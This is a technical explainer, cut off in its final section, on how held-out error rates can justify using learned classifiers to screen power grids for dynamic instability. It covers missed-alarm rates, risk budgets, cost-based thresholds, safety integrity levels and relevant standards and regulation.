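# Acceptance criteria for learned classifiers in safety-critical control: what held-out error rates can and cannot justify

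## How learned classifiers screen a power grid for instability

A learned classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes using a rule that an algorithm has fitted to labelled examples. Engineers have proposed using such programs in safety-critical control, where equipment failure can hurt people or cut off a service they depend on. Before anyone relies on a classifier, somebody has to set an acceptance criterion, which states how often it may be wrong and what evidence would show that it stays within that limit. The evidence is usually a held-out error rate, which is the share of cases the classifier gets wrong in a held-out test set. Developers keep these labelled cases out of training and model selection and use them only to estimate error.

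Power grids are convenient for studying how much a count of held-out errors can justify, because engineers can define grid failure and use a simulator to label as many cases as computing time allows. Neither is true of language models and AI agents, so the reasoning is easier to check on a grid first.

### Security and the N-1 rule

A transmission grid links power stations to cities and factories through high-voltage lines, transformers and buses, which are the nodes where the equipment connects. Cremer and Strbac (2019), in *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment*, distinguish adequacy from security. Adequacy means having enough supply over months and years, while security is the short-term ability to withstand a sudden disturbance without interrupting anyone's supply.

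The disturbances are contingencies, credible sudden failures that the grid should survive, such as a short circuit that takes out a line. Operators traditionally work from a fixed list of contingencies based on the N-1 rule, which requires a grid with N major components to keep running after the loss of any one of them. Whether it would do so depends on the state of the grid at that moment, so operators have to repeat the check as conditions change. Losing a certain line may have no effect at four in the morning but overload neighbouring lines at the evening peak. Each check therefore covers one operating state and one contingency, and an insecure case is a pair in which the grid would lose stability or break its limits.

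Static analysis, the easier half, checks whether line loadings and voltages stay within their limits once the grid has settled after a fault. Dynamic analysis covers the seconds before that and whether the grid settles at all. Synchronous generators on a grid turn in step. A short circuit close to one of them stops it from delivering its power while the turbine keeps driving it, so it speeds up. If the protection equipment clears the fault too late, the generator falls out of step with the rest. Voltages can also collapse, and frequency can drift out of range when a large gap opens between generation and load.

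To find out, engineers run a time-domain simulation, which solves the machines' equations of motion together with the network equations, step by step, and then examine the resulting curves. Analytical shortcuts exist, but Shen, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *LLaTSA*, note that model dependence, conservatism and difficulty of implementation limit their use on practical systems. Simulation is accurate but slow, taking about 57 seconds per run for the French grid on a computing cluster, according to Cremer and Strbac.

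A hypothetical transmission operator, whose figures stay fixed from here on, helps show how bad that is. It records a new operating state every 15 minutes, or 35,040 a year, and checks each one against 100 contingencies, which gives 3,504,000 state-contingency pairs a year. One percent of these pairs, or 35,040, are insecure, an average of one per state. Each contingency actually occurs 0.1 times a year, so the operator experiences about ten faults a year.

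The 100 simulations for a single state take 57 seconds each, or 95 minutes if they run one after another, and six newer states arrive in that time. Running seven simulations in parallel would be enough to keep up, so speed is less of an obstacle than usually claimed if the operator only checks the present state. Looking ahead takes far more computing. Wind and solar output make the next few hours uncertain, and simulating a thousand plausible versions of them would take 100,000 simulations, or 66 days in sequence. Finishing within a quarter of an hour would require more than 6,000 simulations in parallel. According to Cremer and Strbac, most operators leave dynamic security out of real-time work and keep to static limits that are stricter than they would otherwise need. The stricter limits add safety, but the grid then carries less cheap power than it could.

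### From simulated faults to a label in milliseconds

Developers avoid the problem by simulating a large number of cases offline and fitting a classifier to the results. The control room then runs only the classifier.

Developers first build a database of operating states from historical records and synthetic variations on them, which they generate by changing loads and generator outputs and solving for the steady state. Historical records contain few insecure states, and after many secure ones, another adds little information. Developers therefore seek out states near the stability limit, for instance by importance sampling, which draws informative cases more often than they occur in operation. As a result, the share of insecure cases in the finished database is largely the developers' choice, which affects how the test results should be interpreted.

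Then each pair needs a label. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Power-Grid Representation for Reuse Across Network Structures and Computational Tasks*, describe in detail how they produced theirs. They placed three-phase short circuits at the ends of lines and at some points between, varied the time until the fault cleared, and simulated every event for 12 seconds. An event counted as unstable if generator angles drifted 500 degrees apart, if the lowest bus voltage in the final second was under 0.9 of its nominal value, or if the frequency stayed more than 2% away from nominal for half a second; a few further voltage rules completed the definition. Shen and colleagues describe a simpler index for loss of synchronism:

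TSI = (δ_T − Δδ) / (δ_T + Δδ)

Here Δδ is the largest angle between generators, δ_T is a chosen threshold, and a negative value means unstable. Both rules reduce a continuous curve to a yes-or-no label. Under the voltage rule, cases that end at 0.899 and 0.901 of nominal voltage can get opposite labels, although an engineer would see hardly any difference between them. The label also records the simulated outcome, and the real grid may behave differently.

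Developers then train the classifier on inputs that describe the grid before the fault (loads, power injections, bus voltages and phase angles). Some train one model per contingency. Others, including Huang and colleagues, add a description of the fault to the inputs and train a single model for all contingencies. This avoids training many models, but developers have to update the whole model when the network changes, whereas with separate models they update only the affected ones. Developers have used decision trees, support vector machines and neural networks as classifiers. These typically output a score, which a threshold converts to "secure" or "insecure". Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

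Developers can also adjust the balance between missed insecure cases and needless alarms during training. Cremer and Strbac point out that weighting a missed insecure case three times as heavily as a needless alarm has the same effect as including every insecure case three times in the training data. After such a change, the score can no longer be read as a probability for ordinary operation, and using it as one requires calibrating it on separate data.

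Developers test the finished classifier by running it on the held-out cases and comparing its labels with the simulator's. One operating state yields many events, because the fault can occur at different points and last for different lengths of time. If some of those events are used for training and nearly identical ones for testing, a classifier could score well by memorising the state. Huang and colleagues avoided this by drawing their test events from operating states they had excluded from training the stability model.

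In the control room, the classifier takes the measured or forecast state of the grid and returns a label for each contingency. Cremer and Strbac report well under 0.1 seconds per prediction, so screening 100 contingencies one at a time takes less than ten seconds. This happens before any fault, so the operator can shift generation while a line is still in service if it confirms that the grid would not survive losing that line. The system that Shen and colleagues built instead takes the first measurements after a fault and predicts how the rest of the disturbance will unfold, to support emergency action. Its prediction shows the shape of the response, which a label does not, but it comes too late for preventive action.

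### Why accuracy is the wrong number

The confusion matrix of a two-class classifier is a table that counts its two kinds of correct output and two kinds of error. A missed alarm is an insecure case that the classifier labels secure. A false alarm is a secure case that it labels insecure. The missed-alarm rate, β, is the share of insecure cases that are missed alarms. Many papers report recall, which is 1 − β. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are insecure, which is 1% in the running example.

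Here are the four counts for three imaginary classifiers over one year of the operator's 3,504,000 pairs:

| Classifier | Insecure, caught | Insecure, missed | Secure, false alarm | Secure, passed | Accuracy | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises an alarm | 0 | 35,040 | 0 | 3,468,960 | 99.0% | 100% |
| Misses half | 17,520 | 17,520 | 0 | 3,468,960 | 99.5% | 50% |
| Misses one in a hundred | 34,690 | 350 | 17,170 | 3,451,790 | 99.5% | 1% |

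A program that prints "secure" whatever the input is 99% accurate. The other two have the same accuracy as each other, and one of them misses fifty times as many insecure cases. The reason is plain once accuracy is split into its parts. With prevalence π and a false-alarm rate α (the share of secure cases that set off an alarm),

1 − accuracy = πβ + (1 − π)α.

At a prevalence of 1%, β has a weight of one hundredth in the sum. Rearranging the formula shows that β is at most (1 − accuracy)/π, which is the tightest upper bound that accuracy alone can give. For an accuracy of 99.5%, this bound is 50%, as in the second row of the table. To guarantee a β of at most 1% from accuracy alone, the classifier would need to be right 99.99% of the time.

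The two errors also differ in their consequences. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary simulation or, at worst, causes the operator to move some generation unnecessarily. A missed alarm is not checked further, but it does harm only if the fault occurs while the grid is in that state, so the tolerable rate of missed alarms depends on how often faults happen and how much damage they do. Some papers report the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. F1 is better than accuracy, but precision also depends on prevalence. The usual form of the score also gives precision and recall equal weight, which is unsuitable when a missed alarm can lead to a blackout and a false alarm may waste only a minute of computing.

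### What current classifiers achieve

Huang and colleagues trained a large network, the encoder, to turn any grid into a standard set of numerical vectors. They then froze the encoder and trained a smaller network that takes those vectors and a description of the fault as input. For the stability task, they used 23,250 simulated fault events for training and held out 5,700 for testing, all from the same two small test grids of 118 and 36 buses. The results on the 70,000-bus network mentioned in the paper's abstract are for other tasks, such as calculating power flows.

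On the 118-bus grid, accuracy was 92.9% and recall of unstable events was 97.5%, so β was 2.5%. On the 36-bus grid, accuracy was 91.5% and β was 10.5%. These are medians over five training runs. Across those runs, β ranged from 1.3% to 3.5% on the 118-bus grid and from 6.4% to 12.2% on the 36-bus grid. An operator would install one trained model, or a fixed combination of several, and would need the error rate of the model or combination it installed.

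The same paper reports recall for each type of instability, which a reader could easily mistake for β. Among the 3,486 unstable events in the test, recall was 88.2% for power-angle instability, 99.2% for voltage instability and 98.3% for frequency instability. These figures measure whether the model identified the type correctly. Most events belonged to more than one type, so the model may still have raised the alarm when it failed to identify power-angle instability. The 11.8% shortfall is therefore not a missed-alarm rate, though it suggests that the model is weakest on power-angle instability.

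Of the 5,700 events in the test, 3,486 were unstable, a prevalence of 61%, against 1% for the invented operator. The researchers varied the fault duration to get both outcomes, which is sensible for training but means that the accuracy and precision they report do not carry over to a control room. β and α carry over better, since each is a rate within one class, but only if the insecure and secure cases in the test resemble those met in operation. If they do, a β of 2.5% would leave 876 insecure pairs a year unflagged, and a β of 10.5% would leave about 3,700. Assuming the whole test's 61% prevalence for both grids, the published medians imply an α of roughly 14% on the larger grid and 5% on the smaller. At an α of 10%, between those two values, the operator would get about ten false alarms for each true one every quarter-hour.

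Ten false alarms for every real instability is a usable ratio for a screen, though it would be hopeless for a device that shed load automatically. Simulating eleven flagged pairs takes ten and a half minutes, compared with 95 for the full hundred. Cremer and Strbac report a comparable saving from a related scheme on French data. They ranked cases by risk and sent only the highest-ranked to conventional assessment, which cut the computation by around 90%. Their labels covered only static security, so the figure is at best an indication for the dynamic case. False alarms do little harm in either scheme because a slower assessment checks them. The classifier alone clears the unflagged cases, and β is the error rate that applies to those.

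β can mislead on its own as well. Huang and colleagues also tried their model on 10,500 events from a 39-bus grid for which it had seen no stability labels. Recall was 100%, to three decimal places. Accuracy was 67.8%, because the model called nearly everything unstable. This is the mirror image of the program that never raises an alarm, and it would send almost the whole list back to the simulator. An acceptance test has to put a limit on false alarms too, if only to make sure that the classifier does some work.

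A further experiment trained the encoder on the stability task instead of keeping it frozen. Mean accuracy on the 118-bus grid rose from 92.4% to 95.3%, although the adapted models had also trained for longer. The comparison includes only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the adapted models missed fewer unstable events or merely raised fewer false alarms.

It is hard to say whether other classifiers do better. Sadric, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Machine Learning*, surveyed nearly 800 papers on methods that treat the grid as a network of nodes and links, and found that many results are difficult to reproduce because standard benchmarks and open datasets are scarce. Recall figures are also not directly comparable between papers that use different grids, fault durations or definitions of instability. A β of 2.5% on a 118-bus test grid is useful as an order of magnitude, but an operator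 would have to measure β on its own grid.

### How far these tools have reached control rooms

A few grid operators have tried classifiers in control rooms. Cremer and Strbac cite publications from 2010 on work in Canada, and from 2016 and 2017 on the European iTesla project, a large collaboration on security tools for interconnected grids. They call the results promising but say that several problems remained.

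Newer sources give little reason to think that such classifiers have since moved from trials into routine use. Sadric and colleagues, whose survey runs to the end of 2025, still list limited real-world deployment among the field's open problems. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, covers machine-learning applications in operations and planning for grid operators generally. On real-time work, ERCOT writes that decision-support systems of this kind can help its operators decide faster, but this describes what the technology could do and is not evidence that a stability classifier is in service. An operator could be running one without publishing anything about it.

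Cremer and Strbac observe that operators have been slow to adopt any probabilistic measure of security because they find the N-1 results satisfactory and the alternatives complicated. This general reluctance accounts for part of the delay in adopting classifiers. The N-1 rule requires a yes-or-no answer for each contingency, which a simulation provides. A classifier's answer comes with an error rate, so an operator who accepts it has to say what rate is low enough.

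## Setting the tolerable missed-alarm rate

A missed alarm does harm only when the fault follows, so an operator can estimate how often a fault would follow a missed alarm, decide how often it would tolerate that, and work back to an error rate.

### From a risk target to an error rate

The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current state of the art. On a power grid, the harm can be a regional blackout, so the tolerable frequency has to be very low. The running example allows one unforeseen instability (one in a case the classifier had labelled secure) in 10,000 years. That number is an assumption, like the operator's other figures, and a real company would have to justify it.

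Grid planners already use a target of this form for adequacy. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, rates the risk of future supply shortages against a criterion of one day in ten years (Moura and Hegerle, *Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, 2026). In a shortage, the operator can usually choose whom to disconnect and for how long, but an instability can spread within seconds, before the operator can make that choice. This is a good reason to set a far lower target for instability, but it doesn't determine how much lower.

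The example operator experiences ten faults a year, and 1% of its state-contingency pairs are insecure. If faults strike without regard to whether the grid could survive them, 0.1 faults a year fall on insecure cases, or one every ten years. The classifier misses a share β of these, which makes 0.1β unforeseen instabilities a year. Keeping that number below 0.0001 requires a β of at most 0.001, so the classifier may miss one insecure case in a thousand. In general,

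β_max = T / (F × π × k)

where T is the target frequency per year, F the number of faults per year and π the prevalence. The factor k is how many times more often faults strike insecure cases than they would by chance, and so far it has been 1.

Assuming that faults and insecure states occur independently is optimistic. Storms cause short circuits and also take lines out of service, which weakens the grid, so faults and insecure states tend to occur together. If faults are ten times likelier on insecure cases, one fault a year falls on an insecure case instead of 0.1, and the tolerable β drops to 0.0001, even though the classifier is unchanged. An operator that has never measured the link between weather and insecurity may therefore be wrong about its tolerable error rate by a factor of ten.

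The table shows the average time between unforeseen instabilities for a few values of β. The first two β values are the medians Huang and colleagues reported for their two test grids.

| β | Faults strike at random (k = 1) | Faults ten times likelier on insecure cases (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 95 years | 9.5 years |
| 2.5% | 400 years | 40 years |
| 0.1% | 10,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 0.01% | 100,000 years | 10,000 years |

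Under this operator's assumptions, the lower of the two published figures is 25 times too high, or 250 times too high if storms matter as much as they do in the last column.

The formula allocates the whole target to missed alarms. A grid can also lose stability because two faults happen almost at once, the simulator was wrong, or the operator acted too late on a true alarm. If the target has to cover these as well, only part of it is available for missed alarms. If that part is half, β has to stay below 0.0005.

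An average β can also hide a high rate of missed alarms for one contingency. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) lists guarantees that engineers can specify for a learned component, including an average error rate, a limit on successive errors and an even spread of errors across types of input. Suppose that each of the operator's 100 contingencies accounts for 1% of the insecure cases. An overall β of 0.1% is then compatible with a β of 10% for one contingency and zero for the other 99. If all faults are equally frequent, the expected number of instabilities is the same as if β were 0.1% for every contingency. But if the contingency with the 10% rate is a fault on a line that runs through a forest and faults five times as often as the average, the expected number of instabilities is five times the operator's target, even though the classifier appears to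 meet it. The operator can prevent this by weighting each missed alarm by how often its contingency occurs, or by capping β for each contingency separately.

A grid's state changes little in 15 minutes, so a classifier that mislabels a case at 2:00 will probably mislabel it again at 2:15. This doesn't change the average frequency of errors, but it means the operator should not count on the next run to catch what the last one missed.

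Some safety engineers compare the new system with the old one instead of choosing an absolute frequency. One such principle is called *globalement au moins aussi bon*, French for "overall at least as good", and appears among the abbreviations in ISO/IEC's report. An operator that makes no dynamic check today has, in effect, a β of 100%, so almost any classifier would be an improvement. But the comparison is fair only if the operator changes nothing else, and part of the appeal of a fast screen is that the operator could relax its strict static limits. If doing so raised the prevalence from 1% to 5%, faults would fall on insecure cases 0.5 times a year. The classifier would then need a β below 20% to keep the grid as safe as before, and below 0.02% to meet the 10,000-year target.

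### The price of the other error

Developers can lower β by moving the classifier's threshold, but this increases false alarms. The operator has 3,468,960 secure pairs a year, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 34,690 false alarms a year, or about 95 a day, which is roughly one for every operating state. True alarms occur at about the same rate, so about half of all alarms would be false.

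How much false alarms matter depends on what follows an alarm. If a simulation checks each one, 95 false alarms a day take 90 minutes of computing, which is negligible. A single machine can finish 15 simulations in a quarter-hour, so with one true alarm per state it could handle a false-alarm rate of about 14%.

The calculation changes if the operator moves generation after every alarm without checking it first. Suppose each move costs 1,000 euros (an invented figure). False alarms then cost nearly 35 million euros a year. True alarms lead to about as many moves again, and all these moves together prevent at most 0.1 instabilities a year. Acting on every alarm is therefore worth the money only if an instability costs about 700 million euros or more. The limit on α can be fairly loose only if the operator has a cheap way to check alarms and uses it before acting.

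### A threshold derived from costs

For each contingency, Cremer and Strbac set a threshold that minimises the expected cost of the two errors, instead of fixing β in advance.

Ordinary training gives missed alarms and false alarms equal weight. Decision trees trained on a six-bus test grid, for a line fault that about half the operating states would not survive, missed an average of 1.3% of the insecure cases and raised false alarms on 1.4% of the secure ones. Such an even split is a poor one if a missed alarm is thousands of times worse than a false one. The balance was worse for another line, with only 11% of cases insecure, where the trees missed 5.4% of the insecure cases and raised false alarms on 0.3% of the secure ones.

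For the cost-based rule, let q be the probability that a case is secure, according to the classifier, and p the probability that the contingency occurs during the period in question. C_M is the cost of a missed alarm when the fault does occur, and C_F is the cost of a false alarm. Labelling the case secure carries an expected cost of C_M × p × (1 − q), since harm requires both the fault and a grid that can't survive it. Labelling it insecure carries an expected cost of C_F × (1 − p) × q. The classifier should output "secure" when the first is smaller:

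C_M × p × (1 − q) < C_F × (1 − p) × q

Collecting the terms in q gives

q > z, where z = C_M p / (C_M p + C_F (1 − p)).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. Each of the example operator's contingencies occurs 0.1 times a year, and a year has 35,040 quarter-hours, so p is 2.85 in a million. With a cost ratio of 10,000 to 1, z is about 0.03. With a ratio of 1,000,000 to 1, it is about 0.74. If a false alarm costs 1,000 euros, an instability costs ten million euros at the first ratio and one billion euros at the second.

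Under the first threshold, the operator treats a case as secure even when the classifier gives it only a 4% chance of being secure. This surprising rule follows from the small value of p, the probability that the fault happens within the quarter-hour. A missed alarm is weighted 10,000 times as heavily as a false one, but only if the fault happens in that time, so missing an insecure case counts on average as 0.0285 false alarms. At a ratio of a million to one, it counts as 2.85 false alarms, which justifies more caution.

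| Cost ratio | z in ordinary weather | z in a storm (p ten times higher) | z if the fault is certain to happen soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 1 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.999999 |

The last column drops p from the comparison and weighs only the two costs. It will matter in a moment.

Cremer and Strbac used costs towards the lower end of this range and probabilities towards the higher end. Their cost ratios ran from 500 to 1 up to 10,000 to 1. In one six-bus example, a ratio of 10,000 and a fault probability of 0.0002 give a threshold of 0.67. In another, a ratio of 500 and a probability of 0.0003 give 0.13. For the French grid they drew both inputs at random from short lists, so those runs show how the method behaves but provide little evidence of what a French blackout costs.

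The operator can change p as the weather changes, and the threshold adjusts immediately without retraining. However, the rule requires q to be a real probability. Cremer and Strbac converted their classifier's raw scores into probabilities using 875 separate operating states, which reduced the average squared gap between the predicted and observed share of secure cases from 0.077 to 0.003. When they applied the threshold to the raw scores instead, the risk was high, especially at large cost ratios. Even the calibrated scores are a weak basis for a threshold of 0.9999, because 875 states are far too few to check whether cases scored at 0.9999 are secure 9,999 times in 10,000.

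The formula also leaves out the cost of acting on a true alarm. Moving generation costs the same whether or not the case is insecure, and in most quarter-hours the fault doesn't happen. With that cost included, the operator should act only when C_M × p × (1 − q) exceeds C_F. If C_M is a million times C_F, the operator should act when the chance of insecurity is above 35%. If C_M is only 10,000 times C_F, the left side can never exceed 0.0285 C_F, so the operator shouldn't act even on a case that is certain to be insecure.

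### The conflict with N-1

An operator that follows the N-1 rule could not accept that last result. N-1 assumes the fault occurs, whether it happens every month or once in a century, which corresponds to the last column of the table. The cost-based rule and N-1 can therefore lead to opposite decisions for the same case and classifier, even with no arithmetic errors.

The argument for using probabilities is that operators following N-1 spend money in the wrong places. N-1 requires the same protection against a fault on a buried cable in calm weather as against one on an exposed overhead line in a gale. The operator could make the grid safer at the same cost by shifting some of the effort from the cable to the overhead line. Cremer and Strbac cite earlier studies in which probabilistic assessment reduced risk compared with a fixed list of contingencies, although those studies covered only static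 security.

Cremer and Strbac acknowledge that N-1 has a good record, and it doesn't need fault probabilities or blackout costs, the two inputs that are hardest to get. Fault probabilities depend on the weather and the condition of ageing equipment, and the cost of a blackout depends on who loses power and for how long. Cremer and Strbac tested their method on the French data with wrong values for these inputs. A hundredfold error for one contingency made little difference. Risk rose markedly when either the fault probabilities or the costs of all 11 contingencies were ten times too high, and drastically when both were. The method still did better than a standard classifier. But errors that affect every contingency together are the main concern, since a storm changes all the fault rates on its path at once. Cremer and Strbac also note that the method can estimate the risk but has no theoretical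 guarantee.

Another objection to minimising average cost is that it treats one blackout costing a billion euros as equal to a thousand incidents costing a million each, which few governments would do.

Neither rule gives a tolerable β. N-1 in principle requires the operator to simulate every pair, which leaves no missed alarms relative to the simulator, so it has never needed a limit on them. The cost-based rule allows as many missed alarms as are worthwhile on average. At 10,000 to one, that could mean missing most insecure cases, and unforeseen instabilities would approach 0.1 a year, a thousand times the example's target. It seems more sensible to use N-1 to define which cases count as insecure, the frequency target to cap β, and costs to choose between the thresholds that satisfy the cap.

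### Safety integrity levels

Other industries have had numerical targets for safety equipment for decades. The most widely used come from IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, which is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that has to act no more than once a year, the level depends on the average probability that it fails when needed. For one that acts more often or continuously, it depends on the number of dangerous failures per hour.

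| Level | Low demand: probability of failure per demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

If β were read as a probability of failure on demand, a "demand" would be a fault that strikes an insecure case. The example operator would then have 0.1 demands a year, which is low demand, and a β just under 0.001 would fall in the band for SIL 3. The storm-adjusted β of 0.0001 would be on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4. Huang and colleagues' 2.5% would be SIL 1, and their 10.5% would not qualify for any level.

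However, the SIL depends heavily on what counts as a demand, so a developer who quotes one for a classifier without defining the demand has said very little. The operator has about four insecure pairs an hour. If each of them is a demand, a β of 0.001 produces 0.004 failures an hour, which is 400 times the upper limit for SIL 1, the lowest level. Under the earlier reading, the same β reaches the second-highest level. That reading is better here because a missed alarm becomes dangerous only when a fault follows.

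Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, propose applying SIL-based limits to learned components. They take their criterion from a technical specification for safety-related sensors, IEC TS 62998-1, on the grounds that a sensor's output also varies with its surroundings. The probability P of a safe output has to satisfy

P > 1 − L/D

where L is the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour and D is the number of requests per hour. This is the error budget from earlier in different notation. With one failure in 10,000 years for L and 0.1 faults a year for D, both converted to hours, L/D is again 0.001.

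Their worked example is a component that measures the distance to an object and, for SIL 3, must be right with a probability of at least 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. Applying that figure to the grid classifier would require an error rate 40,000 times lower than 0.001. The formula happens to give the operator the same error rate if L is the upper limit of SIL 3 and each of the four insecure pairs an hour counts as a request. A wrong distance can put a machine in danger immediately, whereas the grid classifier's errors are nearly always harmless because no fault follows. The error rate therefore doesn't carry over from one application to another, although the SIL might.

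The bands also may not apply to learned software at all. According to Morikawa and Matsubara, the software part of IEC 61508 does not recommend AI for correcting faults. They also believe that current functional safety standards rule out safety requirements with an explicit probability of failure, such as a tolerable β. The reason is partly historical. According to ISO/IEC's report, functional safety first dealt with random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out, but when software took over safety functions, the focus shifted to systematic failures introduced during design. Engineers control systematic failures through how they develop the software, and a measured failure rate is no substitute for that. A classifier's missed alarm is systematic in the sense that the same input always gives the same wrong label, and it resembles a random failure only because nobody knows which inputs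 will come up.

Morikawa and Matsubara also consider acceptance based on past use, which IEC 61508 allows after a long enough record, for instance a year or more with exactly the same software. This would be easy but nearly useless for the example operator. On average, only 0.1 faults a year strike an insecure case, so the operator should expect a year without a missed alarm even from a classifier that misses every fault. Retraining would also change the software, so the record would have to start again.

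The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 fits the problem better because it covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but isn't good enough at its task. Burton explains that it requires developers to define quantitative acceptance criteria for each safety goal. In his formulation, the component must have at least a minimum probability of fulfilling its guarantees when its operating assumptions hold, but the developer still has to choose that minimum. Burton adds that a measured failure rate only approximates the rate in operation, because nobody knows exactly how often each kind of input will occur.

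### Error rates in existing grid equipment

The tolerable rate could also be compared with the error rate the industry already accepts in protection systems, the relays and circuit breakers that detect a fault and disconnect the affected equipment. NERC's *SOR 2025 Technical Assessment* (2025) counts 19,370 operations and 1,085 misoperations across NERC's regions in 2024, a rate of 5.6%, down from 6.4% in 2020. Regional rates ranged from 4.3% in Texas to 12.3% in the northeast. More recent regional figures look similar. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* counts 53 misoperations against 1,223 operations in the western region in the last quarter of 2025, or 4.3%. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* gives a rate of nearly 6% for the midwestern region in 2024, with 2025 on track to be about the same.

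Even if operators tolerate relays that are wrong one time in eighteen, that does not justify a β of 5% for a classifier, because the relay figure combines missed alarms with false alarms. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) defines the rate as all misoperations divided by all protection system operations. Most misoperations are, in effect, false alarms. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS*, a study for the US Department of Energy, found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category, and according to NERC, about half the misoperations in the northeast typically happen when there is no fault. A missed-alarm rate for relays would be the share of faults on which protection should have acted and did not, and the published rate does not give that share.

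The closest equivalent for the classifier is the share of its alarms that are false. At an α of 1%, about half are false, which is far worse than 5.6%. But an unnecessary relay trip takes a line out of service, while a false alarm from the classifier may waste a minute of computing.

It would also be wrong to treat 5.6% as an approved error rate. ReliabilityFirst reports that NERC treats misoperations as a concern because a single one can make a disturbance much worse. Of the 60 transmission-related events that NERC recorded in 2024 under its reporting criteria, 34 involved a misoperation, though the misoperation did not necessarily cause the event. This suggests that an error rate that is harmless on most days can matter a great deal when the grid is already in trouble, the same effect as k in the error budget. Relay mistakes are at least fairly easy to explain afterwards. Incorrect settings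 accounted for 26% of misoperations in 2024, and an engineer can find and correct a wrong setting, which is rarely possible with a neural network's wrong label.

A remedial action scheme acts automatically on the whole grid. It might, for example, disconnect a generator as soon as a certain line trips, to keep the other generators in step. NERC's standard for these schemes, PRC-012-2, sets no permitted error rate. Instead, the grid must still meet its performance requirements if one component of the scheme fails when the scheme should act, or malfunctions and sets the scheme off unnecessarily. The standard is less strict for schemes with a limited impact.

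A classifier that alone decided whether such a scheme should act would be hard to reconcile with this rule. Its designers would have to show that the grid copes when the classifier is wrong, even if β were 0.001 or 0.00001. They would need a second method that fails on different cases, because a second copy of the same classifier would make the same mistake on the same input. It is debatable whether a wrong label from working hardware counts as a component failure, but the purpose of the rule suggests treating it as one.

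### What current rules require of learned components

ISO/IEC's report states that mature functional safety standards do not yet deal with AI, and that some explicitly forbid it. It sorts applications by how much depends on the AI. Levels A1 and A2 cover AI inside a safety-related system, with A1 for AI that can make automated decisions and A2 for AI that cannot, such as a diagnostic aid. Levels B1 and B2 cover AI that developers use only while building the system. Level C is for AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, and D is for AI isolated well enough to have no effect on it.

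The screening classifier fits level C fairly well. The report's example of level C is a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and a screen that misses insecure cases changes how often the grid's protection and remedial schemes have to act. If the classifier's output triggered a control action directly, it would move to A1. The report has a clause on deriving acceptance criteria, but it leaves developers to choose the relevant properties for each application. It is also a technical report, which does not impose requirements, so even if it gave a number, that number would not be binding.

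A successor that sets requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is being developed in three parts. BSI, the British standards body, describes it as joint work by the international committees for AI and for functional safety. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, says Part 1 sets requirements for AI within safety functions and is meant for use alongside existing functional safety standards. BSI's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 contains examples, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* lists it as a committee draft on which voting closed on 11 April 2026. DIN still listed Part 1 as a project in May 2026. The scope of Part 1 covers terminology, risk factors, methods and architectures, and mentions no numerical error limit. A single limit in a general standard would be surprising, since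 power grids and factory robots need very different error rates.

The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, classifies AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of the electricity supply as high-risk (Annex III). Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and providers must declare the level of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't define what level is appropriate, so it sets no numerical error bound for a grid classifier. These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027.

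Whether an advisory screen is a "safety component" is debatable. The Act's recitals describe safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety. An operator could argue that its classifier only decides which cases to simulate first, which is fair if the operator simulates the rest later. But if nobody looks at the cases the classifier labels secure, the classifier is the only check on them.

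A provider that falls under Article 15 could declare an accuracy of 99.5% and appear to have complied. For the example operator, a classifier with that accuracy could still miss half of all insecure cases. A buyer would do better to ask for β at a stated α, broken down by contingency, and compare it with a limit calculated from the faults, prevalence of insecure cases and risk target for its own system.

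## Sizing and reading the held-out test

The example operator needs a β of at most 0.001, and no finite test can prove with certainty that a classifier meets this limit. A classifier that misses one insecure case in 500 still has a 37% chance of catching all 500 insecure cases in a test. An acceptance test has to be large enough that a classifier with too high a miss rate would rarely pass by chance.

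### From a count of misses to an upper bound

Suppose the operator draws n insecure cases at random, independently of one another, from the mix it will meet in operation. (Whether a real test set matches that mix is a separate problem.) The classifier misses each case with probability β, so the number of misses follows a binomial distribution. The probability of at most m misses is

P(at most m) = Σ C(n, i) βⁱ (1 − β)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to m,

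where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. The upper confidence bound is the value of β at which this probability equals 5%. If the true β were any higher, so few misses would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance. Over many repeated tests, the bound lies above the true β at least 95% of the time.

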